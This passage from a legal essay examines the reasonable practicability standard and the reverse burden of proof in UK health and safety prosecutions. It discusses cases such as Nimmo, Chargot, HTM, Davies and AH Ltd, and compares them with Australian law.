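Size can still affect the result through the number of people at risk. Suppose a ventilation system costs £200,000 whether it protects five workers or 500. If each worker faces the same danger, the system does a hundred times as much good in the larger workplace, so the calculation may require it only in that workplace. If so, each of the five workers would face more danger than each of the 500, the outcome the court in *Howe* wanted to avoid. *Howe* rules out poverty as an excuse but does not settle what to do when a precaution protects only a few people. A standard that applies to every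 workplace with the same hazard would protect the five workers better than separate calculations would.

### Good practice, comparison and expert evidence

HSE starts with relevant good practice, and most decisions about ALARP rely on it. Good practice means standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when a firm applies them properly to the right kind of case. Many of them are in Approved Codes of Practice and HSE guidance. If good practice does not settle the matter, inspectors use professional judgement to compare the risk with the sacrifice. HSE turns to formal cost-benefit analysis mainly for high hazards and new technologies whose failure could be serious. These are often the cases with the least data, and for some risks, including some from AI, nobody may have a credible probability to put into the calculation.

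A firm that follows good practice does not usually have to estimate risks and costs for itself, because whoever set the standard should already have weighed them. That earlier weighing depends on the quality of the information used and may go out of date. HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good enough. It also says that a stricter practice does not become the legal standard just because a few employers adopt it.

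Good practice can also become too rigid. During the assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, some ONR inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool. They relied on a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. One alternative they raised was a ramp that needed a 230-metre-long structure. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, but the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce said the process had added significant time and cost. ONR has since published a policy on good practice. According to the page that carries Wangmo's report, the policy emphasises that the law does not prescribe good practice.

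Comparing options can remove some of the uncertainty about probability. Suppose one guard would prevent half of a machine's accidents for £100,000, and another would prevent 90% for £120,000. The second is better value however often accidents happen, because the unknown accident rate affects both guards equally. The firm still needs some idea of that rate to decide whether it has to buy either. HSE asks firms to compare each option with the present situation. For a new installation, it asks them to start from a design they know to be reasonably practicable and consider whether they can improve on it.

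In court, expert witnesses can explain what similar firms did, what alternatives were available, how well those alternatives would have worked and what they would have cost. A jury can use that evidence without putting a price on a life. But the evidence has to address the right question, and Lord Kerr complained in *Baker* that Mr Bramer's advice did not. A firm that relies on cost also needs some evidence of it, as the Coal Board found, even if it does not need a full cost-benefit analysis.

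## What the prosecution and the defendant each have to prove

The Coal Board bore the burden of proof in *Edwards* because the Coal Mines Act put the duty and the defence in separate sections. But section 29 of the Factories Act 1961 put the duty and its qualification in a single sentence. An injured worker could argue that the qualification was a defence, which the employer had to prove. The employer could argue that the qualification limited the duty itself, so the worker had to prove every element of the breach. The House of Lords chose between these readings in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons Ltd* (1967), a Scottish compensation claim.

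### Nimmo and the pulp bales

In May 1964 Alexander Nimmo was unloading bales of pulp from railway wagons at a factory. The bale he was standing on tipped up, and he fell and fractured his skull and three ribs. He sued his employer under section 29, alleging that the bales were insecure and that his place of work was therefore unsafe. He deliberately did not allege that the employer could reasonably have made it safe. The employer, which had not loaded the wagons, argued that he had no case without that allegation. The Scottish courts agreed and dismissed the claim.

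Lord Reid explained why it mattered who had the burden of proof. If the worker had it, he would have to describe a way of making the bales safe and support it with evidence, whereas if the employer had it, the worker could wait for the employer's witnesses and cross-examine them.

The House of Lords found for Nimmo by three to two and sent the case back to Scotland. The majority held that if a statute's wording does not show who bears the burden of proof, a court should consider the mischief the Act was aimed at and how easily each side could prove the point. Both considerations favoured Nimmo, because the Act was meant to make workplaces safe and an employer is better placed than a labourer to say how else a wagon could have been unloaded and what that would have cost.

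Lord Reid, in the minority, started from the criminal law. Breach of section 29 was an offence, and he could not see how a worker could win without proving every fact that made up the offence. He compared it with the offence a parent commits if a child fails "without reasonable excuse" to attend school regularly. The official form of charge included those words, so in his view the offence was absence without a reasonable excuse, rather than absence alone. By the same reasoning, an unsafe workplace was an offence under section 29 only if the employer could reasonably have made it safe.

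The grammar strongly supports his objection. But he also assumed that the burden must be the same in civil and criminal cases. Once the majority had ruled for Nimmo, that premise implied that a prosecuted employer also had to prove its excuse. Seven years later Parliament wrote that rule into section 40 of the 1974 Act. Ministers had good reason to want the burden "beyond doubt", because Nimmo had been decided by three to two on similar words.

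### The order of proof

A prosecution under section 2 or 3 of the 1974 Act raises three issues in turn.

| Issue | Who must prove it | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The defendant owed the duty | Prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| The people it protects were exposed to a material risk | Prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| It was not reasonably practicable to do more | Defendant | Balance of probabilities |

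Judges often put these issues to the jury as written questions. The Court of Appeal's *R v Squibb Group Ltd* (2019) records the questions from the trial of a demolition contractor whose workers had disturbed asbestos in a school. On the charge concerning its employees, the judge asked whether the jury was sure that Squibb was an employer, whether it was sure that one or more employees had been exposed to the risks of asbestos, and whether Squibb had proved that it did all that was reasonably practicable to reduce that exposure. Squibb admitted the first two points, so the trial was about the third. (The judgment cites section 33 for the burden of proof, but the rule is in section 40.)

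In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, Lord Justice Tuckey said that the prosecution's task of proving the duty and the exposure to risk "is not a formality", and gave the example of an accident whose cause is unknown or debatable. Six years later, the House of Lords upheld convictions in a case involving such an accident.

### Chargot and the unexplained death

Shaun Riley died in January 2003 while driving a dumper truck on a construction site. CMS's *R v Chargot* reports that the truck tipped onto its side and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw it happen. The investigation found various shortcomings but never established the cause. A jury convicted his employer, the principal contractor and a director of both companies.

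The defendants argued that the prosecution should have had to identify and prove the acts or omissions that breached the duty. Otherwise, a defendant has to show that it did enough without knowing for certain what else it should have done. According to Casemine's *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*, the charges referred only to risks "in relation to the driving or use of dumper trucks".

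The House of Lords rejected the argument. Lord Hope, whose speech the Court of Appeal quoted at length in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), said that sections 2 and 3 "describe a result which the employer must achieve or prevent". The prosecution has to prove only that the employer failed to do so, and the burden then passes to the defendant. Sections 4 to 6 instead list particular measures, so a prosecutor who relies on them must say which one the defendant failed to take.

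The detail the prosecution must give depends partly on whether anyone was hurt. If a worker is injured, Lord Hope said, "the facts will speak for themselves", since otherwise "there would have been no accident". If nobody was hurt, the prosecution must identify the particular risk and show how the defendant broke its duty. Under section 3 it may also have to show how the defendant's business affected the injured person. According to LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008), a note from a London solicitors' association, the overriding test is whether the defendants had fair notice of the case against them.

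Lord Hope's remark about accidents is too broad if taken literally, because people also get hurt by everyday hazards that no employer created. He recognised this by citing *R v Porter* (2008), in which a pupil lost his footing on a playground step, with tragic consequences. The Court of Appeal quashed the headmaster's conviction because there was no evidence that the school had exposed the child to a real risk. An accident is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence of a material risk.

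Jurors do not have to agree on a specific failure, because specific failures are not part of the offence. An employee charged under section 7 has more protection. In *R v Beckingham* (2006), the prosecution alleged ten acts or omissions by a council employee over a risk of Legionnaires' disease. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the judge had not told the jurors that they must all be sure of at least one of the ten.

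In practice the prosecution usually says what the defendant should have done. Its evidence for this may include expert opinion, industry guidance or what other firms do. HSE advises its prosecutors to present this evidence as part of their own case, because they may not get another chance once that case has closed. HSE calls this "advance rebuttal". So a defendant normally knows which precautions it has to address, even though the prosecution does not have to prove that any of them was reasonably practicable.

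### What counts as a material risk

Lord Hope said in *Chargot* that the Act is directed at material risks, which "any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against", and not at "trivial or fanciful" ones. Defendants took the reference to a reasonable person as a further element that the prosecution had to prove.

The Court of Appeal disagreed in *EGS*, a case about electric gates at a block of flats. The exit button was on the inner face of a pillar, with a 160-millimetre gap between the pillar and the closed gate. A nine-year-old boy leaned through from the street and pressed the button. The gap narrowed to about 110 millimetres as the gates opened, and he died of crush injuries. The trial judge stopped the case against EGS, the company that had installed the electrical parts, because he thought the prosecution had not shown that the risk was foreseeable or that EGS's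 conduct was connected with the accident.

Lord Justice Dyson (later Lord Dyson in *Baker*) said that the prosecution had to prove neither of those things. It had to show only that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful, which is a question for the jury. It did not have to show that EGS caused the accident. A child could reach the button from outside, so there was a case to answer. EGS's director had seen the gap without recognising the danger, installers commonly put the button in that position, and no standard prohibited it. On the Court of Appeal's approach, EGS could use these points only to support its own defence.

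A court can also infer a risk from an accident that nobody fully witnessed. In *Smith v Gatwick Airport Ltd* (2003), a High Court case, a passenger badly injured a finger while riding a buggy through a closing fire door. An inspection later that day found a screw sticking about 3 millimetres out of the door. The district judge dismissed the charge because no witness could say why the door had closed or whether the screw had caught her finger. Mr Justice Harrison held that, as a matter of common sense, there was only one explanation. He also doubted the airport's argument that the prosecution had to show some evidence of a reasonably practicable precaution before the burden of proof could pass to the defendant.

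The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. In the Court of Appeal case *Exolum Pipeline System Ltd v Health and Safety Executive* (2024), workers dug down to a fuel pipeline to find out whether a temporary clamp was leaking. The pipe was carrying petrol at about 55 times atmospheric pressure. The clamp was leaking "like a fast dripping tap", and the company argued that such a small leak had exposed nobody to a material risk. The court replied that the workers could not have known the size of the leak until they uncovered it, and that it was "pure chance" that it was not larger.

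Juries sometimes acquit an employer after a death. In *R v Electricity North West Ltd* (2018), John Flowers, a linesman, was sawing ivy off a wooden electricity pole when he cut through the belt that held him and fell. The jury acquitted his employer under section 2, but convicted it of failing to plan work at height properly, an offence that does not depend on a foreseeable risk. Because proper lifting platforms were available, the trial judge took the acquittal to mean that there had been no foreseeable risk. The Court of Appeal sentenced on the same basis and cut the fine from £900,000 to £135,000. The verdict alone does not establish this, because the jury could instead have accepted that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

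### Foreseeability on both sides of the line

An employer can also rely on foreseeability in proving its own case. Lord Goff said in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990) that the defendant has to show that eliminating the risk was not reasonably practicable, so the likelihood of harm "is an important element in the equation". His reasoning applies Asquith's quantum of risk in a criminal case.

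Under *EGS*, the prosecution did not have to prove that the risk was foreseeable. The Supreme Court then decided in *Baker* that safety depends partly on what people could foresee, so the Court of Appeal had to reconsider the point in *R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011), two years after *EGS*. It heard that appeal together with one by Veolia, a waste company.

*Sweet tangerine* (McManus and Balysz, 2011) describes the two accidents. At Tangerine's factory, a machine killed an employee who was trying to unblock it without first isolating it. In Veolia's case, an agency worker died in a road collision while picking litter beside a dual carriageway. Tangerine said it could not have foreseen that a man would enter the machine without isolating it as instructed. Veolia said the danger came from a stranger's bad driving.

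Lord Justice Hughes accepted that foreseeability "is part of the enquiry" into whether a material risk exists, but both companies still lost. Veal explains that the court considered the general risk, not how the particular accident happened. A confectioner can foresee that moving machinery may trap someone, and a firm that sends people to work on a roadside can foresee that a vehicle may hit them. The risk is foreseeable even if the firm can't predict the mistake that leads to the injury.

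McManus and Balysz thought this technically softened the law for defendants but would seldom change a result. That is probably right for machines and traffic, but the change could matter more for a hazard that nobody yet understands. If foreseeability is relevant only to the defence, the firm has to prove that it could not have known of the danger. If it also bears on whether there was a material risk, a jury that is unsure whether anyone could have foreseen the danger may acquit before the firm has to prove anything. The later cases seem to follow *Tangerine*. The judge in *Electricity North West* treated section 2 as requiring exposure to foreseeable harm, and the court in *Exolum* called the existence of a foreseeable risk "an objective issue of fact", to which the managers' own expectations were irrelevant.

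### Blaming the employee

Fred Cook and John Crimmins worked for Hatton Traffic Management (HTM), which supplied equipment for roadworks. In January 2002 they had to move a mobile lighting tower. They had done the job before and were under no time pressure, and the accepted practice was to lower the lights first. They moved the tower with its lights raised, and it touched overhead power lines, electrocuting them both. Neither side at the trial could explain why they hadn't lowered the lights.

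HTM wanted to tell the jury that it had trained the men and could not have foreseen what they did. The prosecution relied on a 1999 regulation which said that an employee's "act or default" gives the employer no defence. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* explains that ministers had worded the regulation partly to reverse *R v Nelson Group Services* (1998), in which the Court of Appeal held that an employer can still show it did everything reasonably practicable even if an employee was careless.

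In *R v HTM* (2006), the Court of Appeal ruled for the company. It held that "so far as is reasonably practicable" limits the duty itself and is not a defence, so a regulation that removes defences does not affect that limit. Lord Justice Latham said the court could not prevent a defendant from offering evidence of how likely the risk was to occur.

The reasoning is a little awkward. If "reasonably practicable" is part of the duty, an employer that did everything reasonably practicable has broken no duty, so one would expect the prosecution to have to prove the breach, as Lord Reid argued in *Nimmo*. Section 40 still puts that burden on the employer, and defendants have challenged this combination on human rights grounds. The practical result in *HTM* is easier to defend, because if the regulation had applied, an employer that had given its workers excellent training could not have relied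 on that training in its defence.

Under the ruling, a firm cannot avoid conviction merely by showing that a worker was careless. CMS's *R v HTM reasonable practicability examined* notes that employers should expect workers to take shortcuts when they gain something by it. For example, a worker who reaches into a blocked machine without isolating it saves time. Cook and Crimmins, however, gained nothing by leaving the tower's lights up, since dragging the three-quarter-tonne tower 15 metres that way was harder than lowering them first.

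### The burden in figures

Percentages can show what section 40 changes, although courts do not ask jurors for them. Suppose a jury is sure that a firm exposed its workers to a material risk. The table gives the verdict for three estimates the jury might make of the chance that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

| Chance that nothing more was reasonably practicable | Verdict under section 40 | Verdict if the prosecution had to disprove it |
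| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Guilty | Guilty |
| 45% | Guilty | Not guilty |
| 60% | Not guilty | Not guilty |

If the jury thinks there is a 45% chance that the firm did all that was reasonably practicable, the firm has not proved its case to the civil standard. But a 45% chance is far more than a reasonable doubt, so the firm would be acquitted if the prosecution bore the burden of proof. At 60%, the firm wins whichever side bears the burden. The reverse burden therefore changes the verdict only when the jury has a reasonable doubt but does not think the firm's case is more likely than not to be true.

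Whether the reverse burden changes the verdict also depends on how a court reads "reasonably practicable". Suppose a machine guard would have cost £90,000 and nobody knows exactly how much harm it would have prevented. The jury thinks it 60% likely that preventing the harm was worth less than £90,000, but only 45% likely that it was worth less than £30,000. The firm succeeds if it has to prove only that the guard cost more than it was worth, but fails if it has to prove that the guard cost more than three times what it was worth. If the prosecution had borne the burden, the firm would have won on both tests.

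The number of possible precautions matters too, because the firm has to show that it did not need to take any of them. Suppose there were four, and the jury thought it 85% likely for each that the firm could reasonably leave it out. If those chances were independent, the chance that the firm could reasonably leave out all four would be about 52%, just enough for an acquittal. A fifth precaution would lower it to 44%. In practice the chances are rarely independent, and no judge would direct a jury to multiply them, but the example shows how much a defendant gains when the prosecution commits itself to one or two specific precautions.

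### Evidence that discharges the burden

HTM's trial began in July 2007, but the judge abandoned it after the defence asked what precautions the company should have taken. The prosecution said it had no duty to disclose them, and the judge disagreed. At the second trial, in January 2008, the judge accepted that reasonable practicability depended on four matters:

- whether there was an appreciable risk to employees;
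- how likely it was to materialise;
- how far existing measures dealt with it;
- how effective and how costly further measures would be.

HTM had good evidence on the third point. It had trained its staff about overhead power lines and told them not to move the lights while they were raised. Signs on the towers repeated the warning. The prosecution said HTM should have carried out a formal risk assessment for placing a tower near power lines and taken specific measures to prevent contact. But another written warning would probably have made little difference to men who had ignored their training and the sign in front of them. The jury acquitted HTM unanimously.

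The company in *Exolum* had a much weaker defence. Its own policy was to reduce the pressure and switch to a less volatile fuel if it suspected a leak. All the experts agreed that this was prudent and that the company could have done it while preparing to dig. Instead, managers kept petrol in the pipe at full pressure and told the team to carry on digging even after the project manager on site had reported a strong likelihood of a leak. When they finally ordered the switch to diesel, they expected it to take less than 16 hours. The appeal was about whether there had been a material risk, and the jury gave no reasons for its unanimous verdict. Still, a firm can hardly prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable when its own policy requires it and it takes the same precaution a few hours later.

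Official codes can have a similar effect. HSE explains that, under section 17 of the 1974 Act, a court will treat failure to follow a relevant provision of an Approved Code of Practice as proof of a breach, unless the defendant shows that it met the requirement in another way. A firm that followed the code can defend itself much more easily.

*Squibb* is the oddest of these cases because the jury, on the same evidence, convicted the company of failing to protect its employees and acquitted it of failing to protect everyone else. The main contractor had assured Squibb that all the asbestos was gone from the areas where Squibb was to work. The prosecution said Squibb should have read the asbestos survey, seen from the caveats that the survey was inadequate, and asked for a better one before demolishing anything. Squibb's defence was that it could rely on the assurance and that the survey, reasonably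 read, confirmed it. Squibb's employees gave equivocal evidence about whether they had looked at the survey.

The Court of Appeal found a rational basis for the difference. The employees who knocked down the walls and cleared the rubble had breathed much more asbestos than anyone else, and a greater risk justifies more onerous precautions. Squibb had also reduced the risk to others by working in the school holidays, closing staircases, putting up plastic sheeting and taking the rubble out by a fire escape.

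This explanation is not wholly convincing. The main step that the prosecution said Squibb had missed, reading a survey, was the same for both groups. Protecting others, such as a caretaker, would have taken no more money or effort than protecting Squibb's employees alone. The jury may have thought that one conviction was enough. In *Electricity North West*, decided a few months earlier, the court had quoted Lord Bingham's remark that a jury "is not a precise instrument".

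Squibb did better on sentence, where it had figures for the risk. Crimeline's *Squibb Group Limited* summary reports that Squibb's expert estimated about 90 deaths if 100,000 people had the same exposure as its employees. The prosecution offered no estimate, and the Court of Appeal reduced the fine from £400,000 to £190,000 because the likelihood of harm was low. At HSE's current value for a death, doubled for cancer, that exposure represents about £4,000 of harm per worker. A better survey that prevented it for a team of ten would have been worth about £40,000, even before any extra weight is given to safety.

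The trial judge's directions also bear on the dispute over gross disproportion. He told the jurors to weigh the benefit of each step against "the burden which would have been involved" in taking it. In the passages the Court of Appeal quoted, he did not say that the burden had to be grossly disproportionate, or even disproportionate, before a firm could leave a step out. The court said that nobody had criticised these directions or could have done so. Neither side had raised the question of how disproportionate the burden must be, so this remark does not settle the dispute. But a jury following the directions could acquit a firm that had failed the test HSE gives its inspectors.

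## Whether the reverse burden is fair

Under section 40, a jury that thinks there is a 45% chance that an employer did everything reasonably practicable must still convict. Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights requires courts to presume anyone accused of a crime "innocent until proved guilty according to law". The Human Rights Act 1998 requires British courts to interpret statutes compatibly with the Convention where possible. Since the Act came into force in 2000, defendants have asked judges to "read down" section 40 by treating the words "for the accused to prove" as imposing only an evidential burden.

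The Convention permits some reverse burdens. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights held that states may use legal presumptions against a defendant if they keep them "within reasonable limits" that take account of what is at stake and the rights of the defence. British courts therefore ask whether section 40 is proportionate, meaning whether society needs it enough to justify convicting people who may have done nothing wrong.

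### Klockner Moeller

CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* describes *HSE v Klockner Moeller*, a Crown Court case in which a company was charged under section 6 of the 1974 Act, which covers those who design, make, import or supply articles for use at work. In May 2002, Judge Robertshaw ruled that the company had only to "give sufficient evidence to raise the issue" of reasonable practicability. The prosecution would then have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

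He was following *R v Lambert* (2001), in which a man said he did not know that the bag he was carrying contained cocaine. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 required him to prove this. The House of Lords thought that a legal burden on this point undermined the presumption of innocence, and read the Act as imposing only an evidential burden. The man still lost his appeal, because the Human Rights Act did not apply to his earlier trial.

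Judge Robertshaw thought that failing to take reasonably practicable steps was "the very essence and substance of the offence". If the company had to disprove that failure, the prosecution would have to prove only formal matters that nobody disputed. He saw no "pressing social need" for such a rule. He accepted that employers could still bear the burden in civil claims, since those lead to compensation rather than punishment. The prosecution had listed the steps it said the company should have taken, and he saw no injustice in making the prosecution prove what it was "prepared and able to allege with such particularity".

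The point about particularity is stronger under section 6 than under sections 2 and 3, because section 6 is the only one of the three that requires the prosecutor to name the missing measure.

### The reasoning in Davies

Other Crown Court judges disagreed with Judge Robertshaw, and the Court of Appeal settled the matter in December 2002 in *R v Davies*. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* reports that David Davies, who ran a plant hire firm, had just told a subcontractor that there was no more work and he could go home. Davies then shouted to an employee to bring a JCB (a digger) down to the workshop and park it near the truck he was working on. The driver reversed with a restricted view and crushed the subcontractor between the two vehicles.

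Davies said that his shouted instruction and the JCB's flashing lights should have warned the man, and that he had done all that was reasonably practicable. The trial judge told the jury that Davies had to prove this on the balance of probabilities. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him £15,000 and ordered him to pay about £22,500 in costs.

Lord Justice Tuckey accepted much of the objection to section 40, in passages that the Court of Appeal later quoted in *AH Ltd*. He agreed that the offence was breach of a "qualified duty", so section 40 made "some inroad into the presumption of innocence". He was less concerned that a defendant had to disprove part of the offence than that the defendant "may be convicted while a reasonable doubt exists", a risk the state had to justify.

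To decide whether it had, he took three questions from Lord Hope's speech in *Kebilene* (2000), a case about terrorism legislation. What must the prosecution prove before the burden passes to the defendant? Is the defendant likely to find the burden difficult to discharge, or does it concern something the defendant knows or can readily find out? What threat to society is the provision meant to combat?

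Tuckey gave five reasons for upholding the legal burden:

- **Choice.** The Act is regulatory. Duty-holders have chosen to run an activity, probably for gain, and must accept the controls that go with it.
- **The prosecution's share.** The prosecution must still prove the duty and the exposure to risk.
- **Knowledge.** The defendant knows the facts it needs for its defence, so should not find them difficult to prove.
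- **The focus of the trial.** With only an evidential burden on the defendant, the trial would focus on what the authorities said should have happened and not on what the defendant did or ought to have done. In complicated cases, only the defendant might have the relevant expertise.
- **No prison.** The defendant did not face imprisonment. The digest *Regina v Davies* adds that, in the court's view, a conviction did not carry the "moral obloquy" of a truly criminal offence.

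Tuckey also noted that European law allowed states to impose absolute duties on employers, under which even an employer who did everything possible could be convicted. The reverse burden seems easier to justify than such a duty, because it lets the employer escape conviction by proving that it did everything reasonably practicable. But a conviction under section 2 or 3, unlike one for breaching an absolute duty, implies that the employer was at fault because it could reasonably have done more, and a judge will sentence it on that basis.

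The argument from knowledge justifies a *legal* burden mainly when the prosecution could not test the firm's evidence, for instance because only the firm understood its own process. Tuckey had such cases in mind, but section 40 applies equally to simple work, such as directing a digger across a yard. A firm knows what it did, but it must prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable, which often depends on outside experts who could advise either side. Even an evidential burden would make the firm bring forward some of what it knew.

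### Chargot and the arrival of prison sentences

The House of Lords approved *Davies* in *Chargot* in December 2008. *Don't mention rights* (2008), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, quotes Lord Hope's comparison of two earlier cases. In *Lambert*, a defendant might have had no idea what he was carrying. In *R v Johnstone* (2003), a trade mark case, the House had accepted a legal burden because traders can reasonably be expected to take care over where their goods come from. Lord Hope thought employers were more like the traders, because they could be expected to accept the principles behind sections 2 and 3 and "to have the means of fulfilling that responsibility".

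He said the Court of Appeal had decided *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* "essentially for the right reasons", but he had difficulty with paragraph 26 of its judgment, particularly the third sentence. That sentence seems to be the one about real issues arising where "the cause of an accident is unknown or debatable". In *Chargot*, the House upheld the convictions although nobody knew why the dumper truck had tipped over. Casemine also describes the House as clarifying that the prosecution need not prove the cause.

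The reservation matters because Tuckey had relied on the prosecution having to prove something substantial. After *Chargot*, an injury will often be enough to prove the risk. Lord Hope's view of what the prosecution must prove is therefore closer to Judge Robertshaw's than to Tuckey's, though he agreed with Tuckey about the result.

Tuckey's point about prison had also gone out of date. The Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008, passed in October, made breaches of the general duties punishable by up to two years in prison. It came into force the month after *Chargot*. Lord Hope knew about the higher penalties and did not think they made the burden disproportionate. But he dealt with the point in two sentences, and no defendant in *Chargot* faced prison under the new law because the accident had happened in 2003.

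Sentences have become much heavier since *Davies*. *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions* (Green and Moody, 2021) reports that the average fine per conviction rose from £27,000 in 2014/15 to £110,000 in 2019/20. Discussing individual defendants, it reports that around 8% of convictions in 2019/20 led to immediate custody, and 31% to a custodial, suspended or community sentence.

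Even so, the risk of prison does not decide whether the reverse burden is fair. The trade mark offence in *Johnstone* carries up to ten years, and the House of Lords still accepted a legal burden. The drugs offence in *Lambert* carries up to life. The two-year maximum makes section 40 harder to defend than it was in 2002, but is not enough on its own to show that the section is disproportionate.

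### The challenge in AH Ltd

In 2021, the company and director charged over the scalding at the nursing home made the fullest challenge to *Davies*. Mrs Justice Thornton ruled for the prosecution before the trial, and the defendants asked the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal.

The company's barrister, Jamas Hodivala QC, first argued that Parliament had put "so far as is reasonably practicable" inside the duty, when it could have imposed an absolute duty and added a separate defence. He cited *Attorney General v Lee Kwong-kut* (1993), in which Lord Woolf said that a reverse burden is easier to justify if the prosecution still has to prove the essential ingredients of the offence. Hodivala said Tuckey had called reasonable practicability part of the offence but then repeatedly referred to it as a "defence".

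This argument has some merit. A home that bathes frail residents in hot water exposes them to some risk, and its conduct becomes wrongful only if it fails to take reasonable precautions. But the argument depends too much on drafting. If Parliament rewrote section 3 as an absolute duty with a separate defence, a jury could still convict despite a reasonable doubt about whether the home had taken those precautions. Tuckey was right to treat that doubt as the real problem, however he labelled the issue.

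Hodivala also called the distinction between "regulatory" and "truly criminal" offences arbitrary. The Law Commission had described it as "familiar but misleading" in 2010. He accepted that a trader who pleads ignorance can fairly bear the burden of proving it, as in *Johnstone*. But whether a precaution was reasonably practicable is objective, and the prosecution does not need to know the defendant's state of mind to prove it. This answers Lord Hope's analogy well, especially for a bath valve, because an independent engineer can say what a suitable valve costs and how often it needs servicing.

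His remaining arguments concerned how prosecutions work in practice:

- HSE has ample powers to investigate, as the volume of prosecution material in this case showed.
- Prosecutors always say what the defendant should have done, and both sides nearly always call experts.
- Juries may now draw conclusions from a defendant's silence, which they could not do in 1974.
- Road accidents injured 160,597 people in 2018, yet the prosecution has to prove dangerous or careless driving.

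Some of these arguments are less persuasive than others. The 1974 Act gave inspectors wide powers from the start, and the rule about silence dates from 1994, so both predate *Davies*. The comparison with driving is selective. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords upheld a legal burden on a driver in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit to prove that there was no likelihood of his driving in that state. The best argument is that prosecutors already call evidence about the missing precautions. If they do so in nearly every case, giving them the burden of proof would change the focus of the trial less than Tuckey feared.

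### What the court left unanswered

The Court of Appeal held that it had to follow *Davies* because the House of Lords had approved it in *Chargot*. Lord Justice Bean said there was "nothing disproportionate" in the reverse burden, but gave no independent reasons. He added that, even without *Chargot*, the court would have found it very hard to accept that *Davies* was *per incuriam*, meaning that the judges had overlooked binding law.

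The judges answered the director's barrister, John Cooper QC, slightly more fully. On prison, they said that Parliament had already changed the penalty when the House of Lords approved *Davies*. Cooper also mentioned the notices of contravention that inspectors now issue when they are satisfied that a duty-holder did not take reasonably practicable measures. The judges thought this irrelevant because HSE can prosecute without issuing a notice.

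The judges in *AH Ltd* did not answer Hodivala's arguments about the elements of the offence, the regulatory label or the practicalities of modern prosecutions, or his complaint that Tuckey had deferred too much to Parliament. Tuckey had paid "due regard" to Parliament's choice of a reverse burden, an approach that Hodivala said the House of Lords had disapproved in *Sheldrake*. *AH Ltd* therefore confirms that *Davies* is binding but adds very little to the argument that *Davies* was correctly decided.

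The law firm DWF's *Is it time to reverse the burden of Section 40* (2021) called the defence arguments "compelling, and sensible" and predicted that the case would not be the last word. Green and Moody were less surprised by the outcome and thought that reading section 40 down would effectively override a clear statutory provision. But the drugs statute in *Lambert* also used the word "prove", and the House of Lords still read it as imposing an evidential burden.

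### Who should get the benefit of the doubt

Suppose 100 firms go on trial, and the evidence makes it 45% likely that each did all that was reasonably practicable. A court applying section 40 would convict all 100, including about 45 that broke no law. If the prosecution bore the burden, all 100 would go free, including about 55 that were guilty. Section 40 therefore produces fewer wrong verdicts here. The criminal law normally accepts the larger number of errors because it treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

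One could plausibly defend section 40 for large companies by arguing that wrongly fining a company is less serious than wrongly imprisoning a person. That argument does not justify applying the same rule to Mr Davies or to a director who might go to prison.

A better argument is that the burden affects what firms do before an accident. If nobody at a firm has examined the alternatives to a dangerous process, a jury may be unable to tell whether a safer one was reasonably practicable. If the prosecution bore the burden, the firm could then benefit from a doubt that its own neglect had created. Placing the burden on the firm gives it a reason to examine the alternatives and keep a record. Harold Walker made a similar point in Parliament in 1975, and the Coal Board's lack of evidence in *Edwards* illustrates the problem. An evidential burden would encourage some of this work, but a firm could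 meet it by doing much less.

These considerations suggest treating companies and individuals differently, which section 40 does not currently do. A company would keep the legal burden, while an individual who could go to prison would have only an evidential one. A director's guilt under section 37 depends on the company having committed an offence, so a jury might convict the company and acquit the director because it was unsure whether the company could have done more. That would look strange, but it would reflect the different standards of proof applied to each.

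### Australia tried both rules

Australia has no national bill of rights, so its legislatures have mostly treated the burden as a question of policy. In New South Wales, the Occupational Health and Safety Act 1983 required employers to "ensure" their workers' safety, without qualification. A separate section gave the employer a defence if it proved, to the civil standard, that compliance was not reasonably practicable. Hodivala pointed out that the UK Parliament could have drafted the 1974 Act this way.

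The High Court of Australia's decision in *Kirk v Industrial Relations Commission of New South Wales* (2010) shows how harsh a reverse burden could be. Mr Kirk was a director of a company that owned a farm. He had no farming experience and was in poor health, so he left an experienced manager, Graham Palmer, to run it. In 2001, Palmer was delivering steel to fencing contractors in an all-terrain vehicle when he left the farm road and drove down a steep slope. The vehicle overturned and killed him, and nobody knew why he had gone that way. The state's Industrial Court convicted both Kirk and the company.

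The High Court quashed the convictions. The charges alleged failures to provide safe systems of work and necessary training, but did not identify the measures the company should have taken. Kirk and the company therefore could not know which measures they had to prove were not reasonably practicable. Mondaq's *Kirk decision gives clarity to employers responsibilities under NSW OHS law* describes the defence as "near impossible" to establish under the Industrial Court's earlier approach. The High Court left the burden on the employer, but limited it to the measures the prosecution had named.

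The House of Lords had imposed no such limit in *Chargot* 14 months earlier. The two statutes were worded differently, but an employer in Mr Kirk's position faces the same practical difficulty under both.

The High Court of Australia said that New South Wales "stood apart" from the other states, whose laws limited the duty itself to practicable measures. In *Chugg v Pacific Dunlop* (1990), it had held that under this wording the prosecution had to prove practicability. The House of Lords had decided the opposite on similar words in *Nimmo*. Queensland may have been a second exception, because its government says its 1995 Act also reversed the burden.

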